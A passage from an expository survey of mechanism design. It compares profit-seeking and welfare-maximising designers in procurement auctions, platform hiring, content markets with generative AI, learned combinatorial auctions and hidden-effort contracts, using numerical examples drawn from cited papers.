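One reason is that an indirect mechanism can have bad equilibria as well as a good one. *At What Cost?* (Palazzotto and Cristi, 2026) studies the most common form of public tender, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives its bid. Suppose everyone knows that two suppliers have costs of 1 and 3, and the buyer will accept any price. In one equilibrium, both bid at random from 10 upwards. The cheap supplier bids above b with probability 7/(b − 3), and the expensive one with probability 9/(b − 1). The cheap supplier then expects to gain 9 from any bid in that range, and the expensive one expects to gain 7. Either supplier would be certain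 to win if it bid below 10, but it would gain less. The expensive supplier wins 46% of the time, and the buyer pays about 18 on average for work that the cheap supplier can do at a cost of 1.

Palazzotto and Cristi prove that a cap on bids restores a guarantee on cost. If costs lie between 1 and 100 and the buyer rejects bids above 100, the average cost of the work in the worst equilibrium is about 14 times the lowest possible. If the cap is about 27 and an outside supplier charges 100 when no bid is low enough, the ratio is about 4. Caps are usually a way to raise profit, but here a planner needs one too.

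Competition between agents also limits what a designer can publish in advance. Dobzinski's *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2018) describes every truthful mechanism as offering each agent a price list that depends on the other agents' types. In Vickrey's auction, worker 1's list has one entry, doing the task for the amount worker 2 reported, so the publisher cannot post the list until worker 2 reports. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Hammond showed that in a large economy the list need not depend on the agent's own characteristics, and that with a finite number of agents it depends on the others' messages. The posted offers of 3/8 and 1/2 earned 6% less than the auction because they did not use the other worker's information.

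The revelation principle ignores the length of agents' reports, but when agents care about combinations of items, the reports can be too long to send. A buyer of ten different items may have a separate value for each of 1,023 bundles, and a direct mechanism requires the buyer to report all of them. Dobzinski counts the different price lists that a mechanism might offer an agent. If agents may value bundles in any way, the mechanism must exchange at least as many bits as it takes to specify which list applies. A mechanism with very many possible lists therefore needs a lot of communication, however that communication is organized. For narrower kinds of preference, the communication can be far shorter than the list. For example, when items are gross substitutes, a higher price for one never lowers demand for another. Bidders can then reach the efficient allocation by answering a manageable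 series of questions, whereas stating full valuations could take exponentially more communication.

Agents also have to find their best option on the menu. *Searchable Menus* (Yang and Dworczak, 2026) studies when an agent can do this by comparing neighbouring options and moving whenever the next one is better. When types differ in a single number and higher types always want more, as in the θ example, designers lose nothing by using only such menus. The restriction does matter for a seller of several goods. The most profitable menu overall may have infinitely many options, but the most profitable searchable menu needs no more tiers than there are goods.

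The mechanism's form also matters if the publisher cannot be trusted with reports. In the sealed second-price contest, for example, it could invent a rival. A worker paid its own bid can check the payment. A published schedule offers the same protection, because the payment depends only on the amount of work. But the publisher can still work out the worker's type from that amount, since θ = 5√x + 3/2, and use it to set harsher terms next time.

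Paes Leme and colleagues mention the credibility of first-price auctions, but they explain the spread of this indirect mechanism by competition among profit-seeking sellers. Google's advertising exchange adopted it in September 2019, after other exchanges had switched. In their model, advertisers use the same bid on every exchange. Suppose two exchanges have equal shares of the traffic, and one runs a first-price auction while the other runs a second-price auction. If two advertisers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids two thirds of its value. The first-price exchange earns 4/9 per auction and the other earns 2/9, so the second has good reason to switch because the first-price format brings in more money. After it switches, both earn 1/3. If the exchanges can also set reserve prices, both still choose the first-price format. Competition pushes their reserves down to about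 0.24 and 0.32, and they earn 0.3875 on average instead of the 5/12 they could earn by agreeing on a reserve of 1/2.

### Why the network papers chose welfare

The remark by Montazeri and colleagues is a fair description of the network papers they cite. Those papers do maximise welfare, but that goal comes from the problem they set out to solve. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, for example, make the sum of the users' valuations the objective before they design any messages or taxes. Sinha and Anastasopoulos define full Nash implementation as ensuring that only the designer's "most preferred outcome" occurs in equilibrium. This definition doesn't specify what the designer prefers. According to *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (2019), the rule that a mechanism implements need not maximise any numerical function.

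Still, these mechanisms suit welfare better than profit. In the shared-link mechanism, the equilibrium conditions are the same as the conditions for maximizing total value. A profit-seeking designer would want different conditions, in which each user's marginal value is reduced by a term for the rent the designer must leave to others. That term depends on the distribution of types, which the designer can't learn from users' messages and so must already know and build into the rule.

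The two schedules for the θ example differ in the same way. If types ran from 4 to 8 instead of 4 to 6, the publisher's best schedule would change to 5x − 5√x − 0.45, but the planner would still post 6√x − 4.9.

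## How much welfare does profit-seeking cost?

The planner and the publisher stand at the two ends of a scale. A regulator, a workers' cooperative or a firm that wants its workers to come back belongs somewhere in between, and a single objective that covers them all shows how much welfare each bit of profit costs. The regulator that Baron and Myerson studied in 1982, for example, maximises the consumers' gain plus a fraction of the monopolist's profit. For a publisher and its agents, the corresponding objective is

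profit + λ·(agents' surplus),

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the designer is the publisher. At λ = 1 it is the planner, because profit and agents' surplus add up to social welfare.

### Putting a weight on the agents' surplus

On average, the publisher pays the virtual cost c + F(c)/f(c) of the workers it hires, and the second term is rent. If a worker of cost c gets the task with probability Q(c), that worker contributes

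profit = average of (v − c − F(c)/f(c))·Q(c),

surplus = average of (F(c)/f(c))·Q(c).

Adding λ times the second line to the first gives

average of (v − c − (1 − λ)·F(c)/f(c))·Q(c).

The designer counts only a fraction 1 − λ of the rent as a loss, so it hires the worker with the lowest weighted virtual cost, c + (1 − λ)F(c)/f(c), and hires nobody if that cost exceeds v.

If costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the weighted virtual cost is (2 − λ)c and the reserve is v/(2 − λ), provided this is at most 1. When there are two workers, v = 1 and the reserve is r, average profit is 2r − 3r² + 4r³/3 and average welfare is (2/3)(1 − (1 − r)³).

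| Weight λ | Reserve | Profit | Workers' surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (publisher) | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.583 |
| 1/4 | 0.571 | 0.412 | 0.202 | 0.614 |
| 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.395 | 0.247 | 0.642 |
| 3/4 | 0.800 | 0.363 | 0.299 | 0.661 |
| 1 (planner) | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1/2 costs the publisher about 5% of its profit and recovers 70% of the welfare lost to its reserve. Recovering the remaining 30% costs another 16% of profit.

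Profit is flat at its peak, so raising the reserve slightly above that point barely reduces profit. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers profit by about 0.0001 and raises welfare by about 0.005. So a publisher with even a slight reason to care about its workers should offer more than the profit-maximising reserve.

The same weight can be used when agents choose how much to do. In the example built on the model of Montazeri and colleagues, it multiplies the rent term that reduces each type's work by 1 − λ. At λ = 1/2 the best rate is 10/3 for every type, so the designer can offer everybody one contract with that rate and a fee of 2.4. Average profit is then 5.00, compared with 5.03 under the publisher's menu. Average welfare is 6.40, compared with 6.30 under that menu and 6.43 under the planner. The single contract therefore recovers three quarters of the welfare lost under the publisher's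 menu and reduces profit by less than 1%.

### The whole frontier

λ can exceed 1 if the designer cares more about the agents than about the publisher. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller with one item and several buyers, whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. It looks for the frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither the seller nor the buyers as a group can gain unless the other side loses. For the distributions it studies, raising λ from 0 without limit reaches every corner of the frontier, and randomising between two neighbouring corners gives the points in between.

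The shape of the frontier depends on the hazard rate, which is the density of buyers at a given value divided by the share of buyers with higher values. Suppose first that the hazard rate falls as the value rises, so the distribution has a long tail of high-value buyers. Suppose also that the distribution is regular, meaning the virtual value never falls as the value rises. Then every point on the frontier is a second-price auction with a reserve between zero and the level that maximises revenue. The auction without a reserve maximises buyers' total surplus, so λ never needs to exceed 1.

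If the hazard rate rises with the value, the best mechanism for the buyers is a lottery that gives the item away for free, because competing for the item costs them more in payments than they gain from it going to the buyer who values it most. In mechanisms between the efficient auction and the lottery, the seller always sells the item but restricts which bids it accepts, which reduces competition.

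Evenly spread costs are the hiring counterpart of a rising hazard rate. To extend the two-worker example past λ = 1, suppose the publisher pays only the worker that does the task, and never more than 1. For any λ between 1 and 2, the designer still runs the planner's auction. Above 2, it picks a worker at random and pays that worker 1. The workers then get 1/2 between them and the publisher gets nothing, so welfare is 1/2. The mechanism that is best for the workers jointly under these payment limits therefore produces less welfare than the publisher's preferred mechanism, which produces 7/12.

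Babaioff and colleagues then use bargaining theory to suggest two points on the frontier that the two sides might agree on. One is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. In the two-worker example, the publisher could get at most 5/12 and the workers at most 1/2. The designer runs the planner's auction with probability 15/17 and the lottery otherwise, so each side gets 12/17 of its maximum. Welfare is 11/17, about 97% of the highest possible.

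For any distribution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution achieves at least half of the maximum welfare. Tossing a coin between the seller's favourite mechanism and the buyers' favourite would give each side at least half of its ideal, so this solution must do so too. The two ideals add up to at least the maximum welfare, because the efficient auction achieves that maximum and gives neither side more than its ideal.

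The guarantee of one half applies to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, not to the whole frontier. At the seller's end, welfare can be a negligible part of the maximum in large markets with a long enough tail of buyers with high values. One half is also the best guarantee possible in general, since Babaioff and colleagues construct a rising-hazard distribution under which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gets barely more than 50% when there are many buyers. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of everybody's gains, does much worse under the same distribution. When each buyer is counted separately, the seller is only one of very many parties, and the share of welfare achieved falls towards zero. If the distribution is regular and has a falling hazard rate, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution achieves at least n/(n + 1) of the maximum with n buyers.

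### The worst cases

In the two-worker example, the profit-seeking publisher loses 1/12 of welfare out of a possible 2/3, or 12.5%. With n workers and v = 1, the fraction lost is (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, which is 25% with one worker and under 2% with five. The loss can be larger when costs are not evenly spread.

Abhishek and Hajek (2010), in *Efficiency Loss in Revenue Optimal Auctions*, look for the distribution of buyers' values that causes the largest loss, measured as a share of the welfare an efficient auction would create. Their simplest case has one buyer with two possible values, and the same reasoning applies to hiring. Suppose a task is worth 10 to a publisher, and the only worker's cost is 0 with probability just over 1/10 and 9 otherwise. An offer of 9 always succeeds and leaves a profit of 1. An offer of 0 succeeds just over one time in ten and leaves a profit of 10, so it earns slightly more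 on average. The publisher therefore offers 0 and loses a surplus of 1 whenever the worker's cost is 9. Average welfare drops from about 1.9 to 1, a loss of 47%.

The loss approaches one half as the gap between the two values widens, but never reaches it. Abhishek and Hajek prove that one half is also the upper limit for any number of buyers with two possible values each, even if the buyers differ. If N such buyers share the same distribution and compete for one item, the loss is below 1/(N + 1).

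The welfare loss can grow with the number of possible values. With one buyer and K possible values, the loss can approach 1 − 1/K. If the highest value is 100 times the lowest, it can reach 82%. In the extreme case, every price earns the seller the same revenue, so even a slight advantage to the highest price leads the seller to choose it and rarely make a sale.

Competition reduces the welfare loss when buyers' values follow the same distribution. For N buyers and a fixed ratio r between the highest and lowest possible values, the loss is at most (1 − 1/r)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows. The bound can fall slowly, and is still 37% with r = 100 and 100 buyers. If the buyers' distributions differ, adding buyers may not reduce the loss. With r = 100 and many possible values, there are cases where the loss is about 64% however many buyers there are, because the extra buyers rarely have high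 values and so do not compete as a second strong buyer would.

Besides setting a reserve, a profit-seeking seller can waste welfare by selling to the wrong buyers. In one example, a seller has four items. Two buyers want separate pairs and value them at 1 each, while a third wants one item from each pair and values the two together at 1.6. Selling to the first two would create welfare of 2. But their virtual values are only 0.4 each, so the seller sells to the third buyer and creates 1.6.

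Aggarwal, Goel and Mehta (2009), in *Efficiency of (Revenue-)Optimal Mechanisms*, rule out the long tails by assuming that the hazard rate of buyers' values never falls. A buyer's value is then below the seller's reserve with probability at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This is because the hazard rate is 1/r at the reserve r and no higher below it, so the cumulative hazard from 0 to r is at most 1, and a buyer's value reaches r with probability at least 1/e. With k buyers, the revenue-maximising auction then achieves at least 1 − 0.632ᵏ of the maximum welfare, which is 60% for two buyers, 90% for five and 99% for ten.

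Another way to measure the gap is to count the extra bidders the revenue-maximising auction needs to create as much welfare as the efficient auction does with k bidders. This number grows with the logarithm of k. When k is ten, eight extra bidders are always enough, but four are not enough for some distributions. When k is a hundred, thirteen are always enough, but eight are not enough for some distributions.

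The number of extra bidders needed grows with k, even though the welfare loss shrinks. The extra bidders only have to make up for the cases where all of the original k are below the reserve. In those cases, when k is large, the best of the k is probably only just below the reserve. The extra bidders must then be almost certain to include somebody above it, which takes more of them.

In the uniform example, the publisher with k + 1 workers creates at least as much welfare as the planner with k workers, for any k. With two workers, the planner creates 0.667, and the publisher with three creates 0.703. But Aggarwal and colleagues show that for every k and every number of extra bidders, there is a regular distribution under which the revenue-maximising auction still creates less welfare than the efficient auction with k bidders.

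### One more worker or a better reserve

Adding bidders can also make up for the profit lost by maximizing welfare, and one extra bidder is always enough. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved that an auction without a reserve and with one extra bidder earns at least as much as the most profitable mechanism without that bidder. If a third worker joins the example and the publisher uses the planner's rule, the publisher pays the second-lowest of three evenly spread costs, which averages 1/2. The publisher then earns 1/2 on average, compared with 5/12 from the most profitable mechanism with two workers.

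With three workers, one way to always get the task done is to run the most profitable mechanism for two workers on workers 1 and 2 and, if neither gets the job, offer it to worker 3 for 1, the full value of the task. This earns 5/12, since hiring worker 3 at that price adds no profit. On average, profit equals v minus the hired worker's virtual cost, so the most profitable scheme that always hires someone hires the worker with the lowest virtual cost. If virtual cost rises with cost and the workers' costs have the same distribution, that is the worker with the lowest cost, whom Vickrey's auction always hires. Vickrey's auction with three workers therefore earns at least 5/12.

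The theorem requires workers' costs to be independent and drawn from the same distribution. That distribution must be regular, which for a buyer means that virtual cost never falls as cost rises. Worker 3 must also be willing to do the task for v, so no worker's cost may exceed the value of the task. Suppose v is 1/2 instead of 1, so that half of all workers cost more than the task is worth. The best mechanism with two workers then sets a reserve of 1/4 and earns 0.115, while the planner's rule with three workers earns only 0.094.

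Aggarwal and colleagues read the theorem as advice to a seller who must choose between raising the reserve and spending money to find customers. A publisher has another reason to recruit, because recruiting doesn't hurt anyone else much. Adding a third worker with no reserve raises average welfare from 0.667 to 0.750, whereas a reserve lowers it. Recruiting also makes the reserve less valuable, since the best reserve adds 1/12 to profit with two workers and only 1/32 with three. With t identical tasks, the theorem requires t extra workers.

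### A platform takes a second margin

Many publishers can reach workers only through a platform, which wants a profit of its own. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) models this situation. The publisher offers the platform a payment that depends on the result. The platform then uses whatever mechanism suits it to hire one of n workers with hidden costs, and keeps what is left after paying the worker. The publisher doesn't see the mechanism, as on sites that keep their ranking and selection rules private.

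In one example, a task succeeds half the time and is worth 4 if it does, so it is worth 2 on average. Each of two workers has a cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The publisher would earn 5/3 if it could see the costs, and 4/3 if it couldn't see them but could deal with the workers directly. Through the platform, it earns 0.77.

The publisher's best contract gives the platform 42.3% of the result, or about 0.85 per completed task. The platform then acts like a publisher whose task is worth 0.85, so it sets a reserve of half that, 0.423. About a third of the time, both workers' costs exceed the reserve and the task goes undone.

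| Two workers, v = 2 | Direct hiring | Through the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the task goes undone | 0 | 1/3 |
| Publisher's profit | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| Platform's profit | none | 0.31 |
| Workers' surplus | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Welfare | 1.67 | 1.21 |

With v = 2 and direct hiring, profit-seeking does no harm, because the publisher's reserve excludes nobody. The platform therefore causes the whole 28% loss. The publisher loses more than the platform gains, and the workers lose as well.

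Economists call this double marginalisation. To get the platform to accept workers with costs up to r, the publisher must offer it the virtual cost of a worker at r, which is 2r here. The publisher then pays 2r for every hire, even when the worker's cost is low. A publisher that hires directly pays, on average, only the virtual cost of the worker it hires. Accepting more workers is therefore more expensive through a platform, so the publisher hires fewer.

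A publisher could avoid the loss by selling the job to the platform. If the platform paid 4/3 up front and kept the whole value of the work, it would hire exactly as the publisher would, break even, and leave the publisher with 4/3. Bai and colleagues credit Rey and Tirole with showing in 1986 that contracts of this kind can remove a double margin, but their own model allows payments only from the publisher to the platform. Like the entry fees in the menu of Montazeri and colleagues, this solution depends largely on whether the party being hired can pay the one hiring. A small client that posts one logo job is unlikely to persuade a large site to pay for it in advance.

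The model lets the publisher set the terms. Bai and colleagues defend this by pointing to competition among platforms, and mention that many requesters left Amazon Mechanical Turk for rivals after Amazon raised its commission to 20% in 2015.

The general results assume that workers are alike. If the distribution of the net gain v − c has a hazard rate that never falls, direct hiring earns the publisher at most 3.03 times as much as hiring through the platform, and the worst-case ratio is at least 2.72. In the example the ratio is 1.73. In the worst case, a publisher that can see the costs earns e², or about 7.4, times as much as one that hires through the platform. Since the publisher's profit can't exceed welfare, this implies that welfare through a platform is at least about 14% of the maximum, which is a weak guarantee. If the distribution is only regular, both ratios can grow without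 limit as the range of possible net gains widens.

For a fixed distribution with a hazard rate that never falls, the loss shrinks to zero as the number of workers grows, but it may take many workers to make it small. In the example with v = 2, a publisher with ten workers earns 1.43 through the platform and 1.82 directly, a loss of 21%. With a hundred workers, the loss is 4.5%. The publisher also has to know roughly how many workers the platform has. If the number could be anything from one upwards, no fixed share guarantees the publisher any given fraction of what it could earn directly.

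### A content market with a broker

In the examples so far, welfare is lost because work goes undone. Profit-seeking can be wasteful even when all the work gets done, as *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) shows with a model of online content. A site needs a certain amount of content in each of several fields, such as sport or music. One creator works in each field, and producing x units costs the creator cxᵖ, where p is at least 1 and only the creator knows c. The site can also use generative AI trained on the creators' work. Human content in one field lets the AI produce some content in the others at almost no cost, with diminishing returns.

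The site must meet its needs in every field, so it sets no reserve and chooses only the mix of creators. As a publisher, it minimises total virtual cost, whereas as a planner it minimises total true cost. Payments follow the usual formula in both cases. The publisher relies less on creators whose rents are high, just as the publisher in the earlier example passed over a cheaper worker to reduce what it paid.

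Ai and colleagues simulate two fields with randomly drawn costs. They also add a broker that signs a contract with the site and then buys the content from the creators.

| Average over the simulation | Site pays | Creators' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher, direct | 15.96 | 5.24 |
| Planner, direct | 20.28 | 4.79 |
| Publisher, through a broker | 30.68 | 9.58 |
| Planner, through a broker | 34.21 | 4.96 |

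Without a broker, profit-seeking raises the cost of producing the content by 9%. If the site acts as a planner instead, it pays 27% more. Ai and colleagues call the planner's revenue loss minor, which is hard to reconcile with that increase.

The broker lowers welfare and nearly doubles both the site's payments and the creators' costs, but the amount the creators keep rises from 10.72 to 21.10. Ai and colleagues prove that, whichever goal the site pursues, using a broker never lowers the site's payments or the creators' costs compared with a planner that buys directly. They conclude that governments should regulate these markets.

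But this broker makes exactly zero profit, unlike the platform of Bai and colleagues. The damage arises because the site and the broker fix the amounts before anyone asks the creators about their costs. After that, a creator's report can't change how much it produces, so a single payment has to be high enough for the most expensive type. In the simulation, costs in one field average about 0.8 but could be as high as 10, and a publisher that must pay as if they were 10 buys far too much in the other field. The planner bases its mix on average costs instead, so its creators' costs rise by only 4%. A site that fixed its amounts in advance and bought from creators directly would have the same problem. The case for regulating brokers therefore depends on whether real contracts have to be this rigid.

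Creators could also form a union that negotiates for all fields at once. The planner would buy the same content, so welfare wouldn't change, but in the simulation the planner would pay 30.68 instead of 20.28. Nobody has solved the publisher's problem against such a union, because the union can misreport several costs at once.

In a separate run with a profit-seeking site, adding AI cuts the site's payments to creators from 30.90 to 16.52 and the creators' costs from 5.66 to 4.47. The creators' rent, which is their payments minus their costs, falls from 25.24 to 12.05. This drop in rent accounts for over nine tenths of the site's savings, and cheaper production accounts for the rest. Ai and colleagues point out that the site benefits far more than society does.

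### Auctions that a network learns

When bidders want combinations of items, nobody has a general formula for the most profitable auction, so profit and welfare have to be compared numerically. In *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) train neural networks that take the bids as input and output who gets which bundle and what each bidder pays. The training objective is a weighted average of revenue and welfare, which is equivalent to revenue plus a weight times the bidders' surplus, as in Baron and Myerson's objective. Changing the weight traces a frontier between revenue and welfare.

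Training penalises regret, the average amount a bidder could gain by misreporting, but only for gains that a search finds, so it doesn't make honesty a dominant strategy.

With two bidders and two items worth between 0 and 1 each, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism achieves the maximum welfare of about 1.33 and collects 0.667 in revenue. The best network collects 1.111. No bidder pays more than its bundle is worth, so welfare under the network must be at least 1.111, or 83% of the maximum. With five items, two bidders of unequal strength and values that depend on the combination of items, the network collects 12.12, which is 73.5% more than the 6.99 collected by the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

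The two-item result needs some caution. Pham and colleagues put the revenue of optimal auctions for this case at between 0.86 and 0.88, and the network earns about 0.23 more with a measured regret of only 0.008 per bidder. Either allowing a very small incentive to lie greatly increases the seller's revenue, or bidders could gain more by lying than the search found. Pham and colleagues warn against reading a low measured regret as proof that honesty is the bidders' best strategy.

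They also apply the method to take-off and landing slots at Washington National Airport, with four airlines whose values they estimate from data on fares, seats and operating costs. The learned auctions earn up to 180% more than the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. The networks can allocate fractions of a slot, so a further step turns each result into a lottery over schedules that use only whole slots. One version of that step averages $536,300 in revenue, 284% above the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Pham and colleagues do not claim that airlines would still bid honestly after this step.

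## What if effort is hidden as well as type?

In most of the examples so far, the publisher could see how much work an agent had done. But a publisher often sees only the result. A firm that hires a salesperson learns whether the customer signed, but not how hard the salesperson tried. Economists call hidden effort moral hazard and hidden types adverse selection.

The publisher can still pay for success. Suppose success is worth 1. An agent that works bears a cost c and succeeds with probability p, and an agent that shirks never succeeds. If the publisher pays α on success and nothing otherwise, an agent that works gains pα − c on average, so it works if α is at least c/p. (An indifferent agent does what the publisher prefers, here and below.)

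A planner with one agent can set α = 1. The agent then gains p − c by working, which is the welfare the work creates, so it works exactly when working raises welfare. The planner does not need to know c or p. Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts*, point out that the single-agent problem is therefore interesting only for a designer that wants a profit. A publisher that gives the agent the whole value of the task keeps nothing unless it charges an entry fee, which most of the models below rule out by allowing payments only from the publisher to the agent.

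### Type A or type B

Suppose there is one agent, equally likely to be type A or type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of working | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Welfare if it works | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lowest success payment at which it works | 0.75 | 0.2 |

If the publisher offers 0.2, only B works, and the average profit is ½ · 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.2. If it offers 0.75, both types work, but it keeps only 0.25 per success and earns 0.1125 on average. An offer in between pays B more without attracting A. So the publisher offers 0.2. The planner offers 1, which gets both types to work and creates welfare of 0.25.

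Hidden effort alone does not reduce the publisher's profit here. If the publisher knew the agent's type, it would pay A 0.75 on success, which averages 0.3, and B 0.2 on success. These payments would just cover each agent's cost, and the publisher would keep the whole 0.25. It loses 0.05 only because it cannot tell A from B. An entry fee would not help, because A works only if success pays at least 0.75 more than failure, and on any such terms B gains at least 0.275 more than A does. That is more than the 0.1 that A's work is worth. The publisher would want to hire A too only if the chance of meeting a B were below 4/15.

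A menu of success payments would not help either, because both types would choose the highest one. *Simple contracts* (2022) explains more generally how menus can hurt a principal. For any given level of effort, a risk-neutral agent picks the contract with the highest expected pay, which is also the one that costs the principal most.

### One ratio orders the types

An agent's type now consists of two numbers, which usually makes the best mechanism hard to find. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, solve the problem for a single task and any number of agents. They start by rewriting an agent's average gain from working:

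pα − c = p · (α − c/p).

The factor p multiplies the gain from every offer, so it cannot change which offer the agent likes best. An agent with a cost of 0.1 and a success chance of 0.5 therefore ranks offers the same way as an agent with a cost of 0.2 that always succeeds, because c/p is 0.2 for both. This ratio replaces the cost used in the auctions, so an agent with a higher ratio can never have a better chance of getting the task.

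An agent decides whether to work after it learns its payment, which may depend on the other agents' reports. This makes lying more attractive, because a liar can wait to see the payment and shirk if it is too low. Bollini and colleagues show that the publisher loses nothing by making each agent's payment depend only on its own report. A liar then knows the payment in advance and gains nothing by waiting.

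The ratio determines what agents do, but the publisher also cares about the chance of success, since it collects 1 only when the task succeeds. Each type's virtual utility is therefore the welfare its work creates minus the extra rent that types with lower ratios receive if the publisher hires it. For B this is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. To hire A, the publisher must raise the success payment by 0.55, from 0.2 to 0.75. B is as likely to turn up as A and would collect the increase whenever it succeeds, which is half the time, so A's virtual utility is 0.1 − 0.275 = −0.175.

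The best mechanism gives the task to the agent with the highest virtual utility, or to nobody if none is positive. If the virtual utilities rise with the ratio anywhere, the mechanism irons them first. With two agents, each equally likely to be A or B, the publisher hires a B whenever there is one and earns 0.3 on average, while the planner creates average welfare of 0.325. Adding the second agent cuts the welfare loss from 20% to 8%.

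To see how the payments work, suppose that only one agent in five is a B. A's virtual utility rises to about 0.03, so the publisher hires an A if it has no B, and lets agent 1 win ties. As in the auctions, it can pay the winner the highest ratio that would still have won:

- If agent 2 reports A, agent 1 wins whatever its type, so it receives 0.75 on success.
- If agent 2 reports B, agent 1 wins only by reporting B, so it receives 0.2.
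- Agent 2 wins only if it reports B and agent 1 reports A, so it always receives 0.2.

Honesty is again a dominant strategy, and Bollini and colleagues prove that these payments earn as much as the best Bayesian scheme, here 0.164.

Paying only on success can also keep a planner from choosing the right agent. Suppose success is worth 1, and agent 2 always succeeds at a known cost of 0.7, creating welfare of 0.3. Agent 1 either succeeds one time in five at a cost of 0.05, or always succeeds at a cost of 0.5. The planner wants agent 1 only in the second case, when it creates welfare of 0.5 instead of 0.15. But the reliable type will not work for less than 0.5, and at that payment the unreliable type would gain 0.05 by claiming to be reliable. The planner needs a fee to separate them. If it charged agent 1 a fee of 0.3 and let it keep the whole value of success, the reliable type would gain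 0.2 and the unreliable type would lose 0.15.

### How much the publisher can lose

Bollini and colleagues compare the publisher's profit with what it would earn if it could see every agent's type but still had to motivate effort. With N agents and K possible types for each, the best mechanism gives the publisher at least 1/(NK) of that benchmark.

For each agent and type, the proof multiplies the type's probability by the welfare its work creates. The benchmark profit is at most the sum of these N·K products, so the largest product is at least 1/(NK) of the benchmark. The publisher can secure that product with a simple mechanism, offering the corresponding agent a fixed success payment equal to the corresponding type's ratio and ignoring everyone else. In the A and B example, the products are 0.05 and 0.2, so the guarantee is half of 0.25, and the publisher gets four fifths of 0.25.

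The guarantee is weak, but no one can improve it by more than a constant factor. Suppose a single agent always succeeds when it works, at a cost of 1/2, 3/4 or 7/8, with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%. Otherwise, its work costs nothing but rarely succeeds, which adds one percentage point to the overall chance of success. Paying the agent 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 7/8 per success makes it succeed 1%, 2%, 4% or 8% of the time and leaves the publisher 1, 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 per success, so the publisher earns 0.01 on average with any of these payments. A publisher that saw the type would earn 0.025 on average, and the gap widens as the pattern continues with more types. With several agents of this kind, Bollini and colleagues construct cases where the publisher gets at most 8/(NK) of the benchmark.

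### Several tasks, and no best mechanism

With several tasks, an agent has a separate ratio for each one, so types no longer have a single order. There may not even be a best mechanism, as Bollini and colleagues show with an example of two agents and two tasks. Each task is worth 1, and each agent can do at most one. Each agent has a 99% chance of being a specialist, who always succeeds at task 1 at a cost of 0.25 and cannot do task 2. Otherwise the agent is a generalist, who succeeds at either task 10% of the time, at a cost of 0.01 for task 1 and 0.2 for task 2.

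The publisher would like to give task 1 to a specialist for 0.25. But a generalist that claims to be a specialist gains 0.1 · 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.015, so the publisher must pay generalists about that much to be honest. It cannot pay cash to anyone who reports being a generalist, because specialists would claim it too. It can, however, offer generalists a small chance ε of doing task 2 for a very large success payment L, which is worthless to specialists. Honesty then requires

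ε · (0.1·L − 0.2) = 0.015.

If ε is 1%, L is 17. If ε is 0.1%, L is 152. When a generalist does task 2, it costs 0.2 and yields 0.1 on average, so the publisher always does better with a smaller ε and a larger L. But at ε = 0 the reward disappears and the generalists lie. Profit therefore approaches about 0.750 without reaching it, while the best mechanism that never assigns task 2 earns 0.743.

The gain is tiny, and it depends on agents valuing a one-in-a-thousand chance of a huge prize at its expected value. A publisher with a cap on its payments does have a best mechanism. For a fixed number of agents, Bollini and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the limit as desired.

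### More than two levels of effort

So far, an agent either worked or shirked, and hidden effort alone cost the publisher nothing. That changes when the agent can choose between several levels of effort, even if the publisher knows everything about its type. Suppose an agent has these options:

| Effort | Cost | Chance of success | Success payment needed | Publisher's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
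| Light | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Full | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The publisher must pay 0.75 to get full effort, which costs the agent 0.5, because the agent would do less for any lower payment. The agent therefore earns a rent even though it has no private type. The publisher is indifferent among the three effort levels, while a planner prefers full effort.

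Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026), in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, recall that with n possible actions, welfare can be up to n times the publisher's profit. They then study principals that each have a job for the same agent and share their results, as a city's hospitals might when they hire one ambulance company. Suppose two principals each offer the job in the table, and together pay 16/15 if both jobs succeed and nothing otherwise. The agent gains 1/15 from either full effort on both jobs or light effort on both, and less from any other combination. The principals earn 14/15 between them, or 0.47 per job instead of 0.25.

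As the number of identical jobs grows, the principals can keep almost all the welfare, whatever the job. They can estimate the agent's effort fairly accurately from many results, so they can reward the right effort while leaving the agent little rent. But the agent's pay for one job then depends on the results of the others. Bhaskar and colleagues find that cooperation brings very little if the other jobs' results may change each payment by only a small fixed amount.

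### Teams

Handing over the whole value fails when several agents share a project, because the publisher can hand it over only once. Aharoni and colleagues study a publisher that sees the value a team produces but not who worked. It promises each member a share of that value. A member that shirks still collects its share of what the others produce, so its reward for working is only its share of what its own work adds. It works if

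share ≥ its cost / the value its work adds.

Suppose ten workers can each add 10 to a project's value at a cost of 1, whatever the others do. Each needs a 10% share of the value to be willing to work. If all ten work, the value is 100, the workers receive all of it, and welfare is 90. An eleventh worker could also add 10 at a cost of 1, but the shares would total 110%. So free-riding limits even a planner, unless it can subsidize the project.

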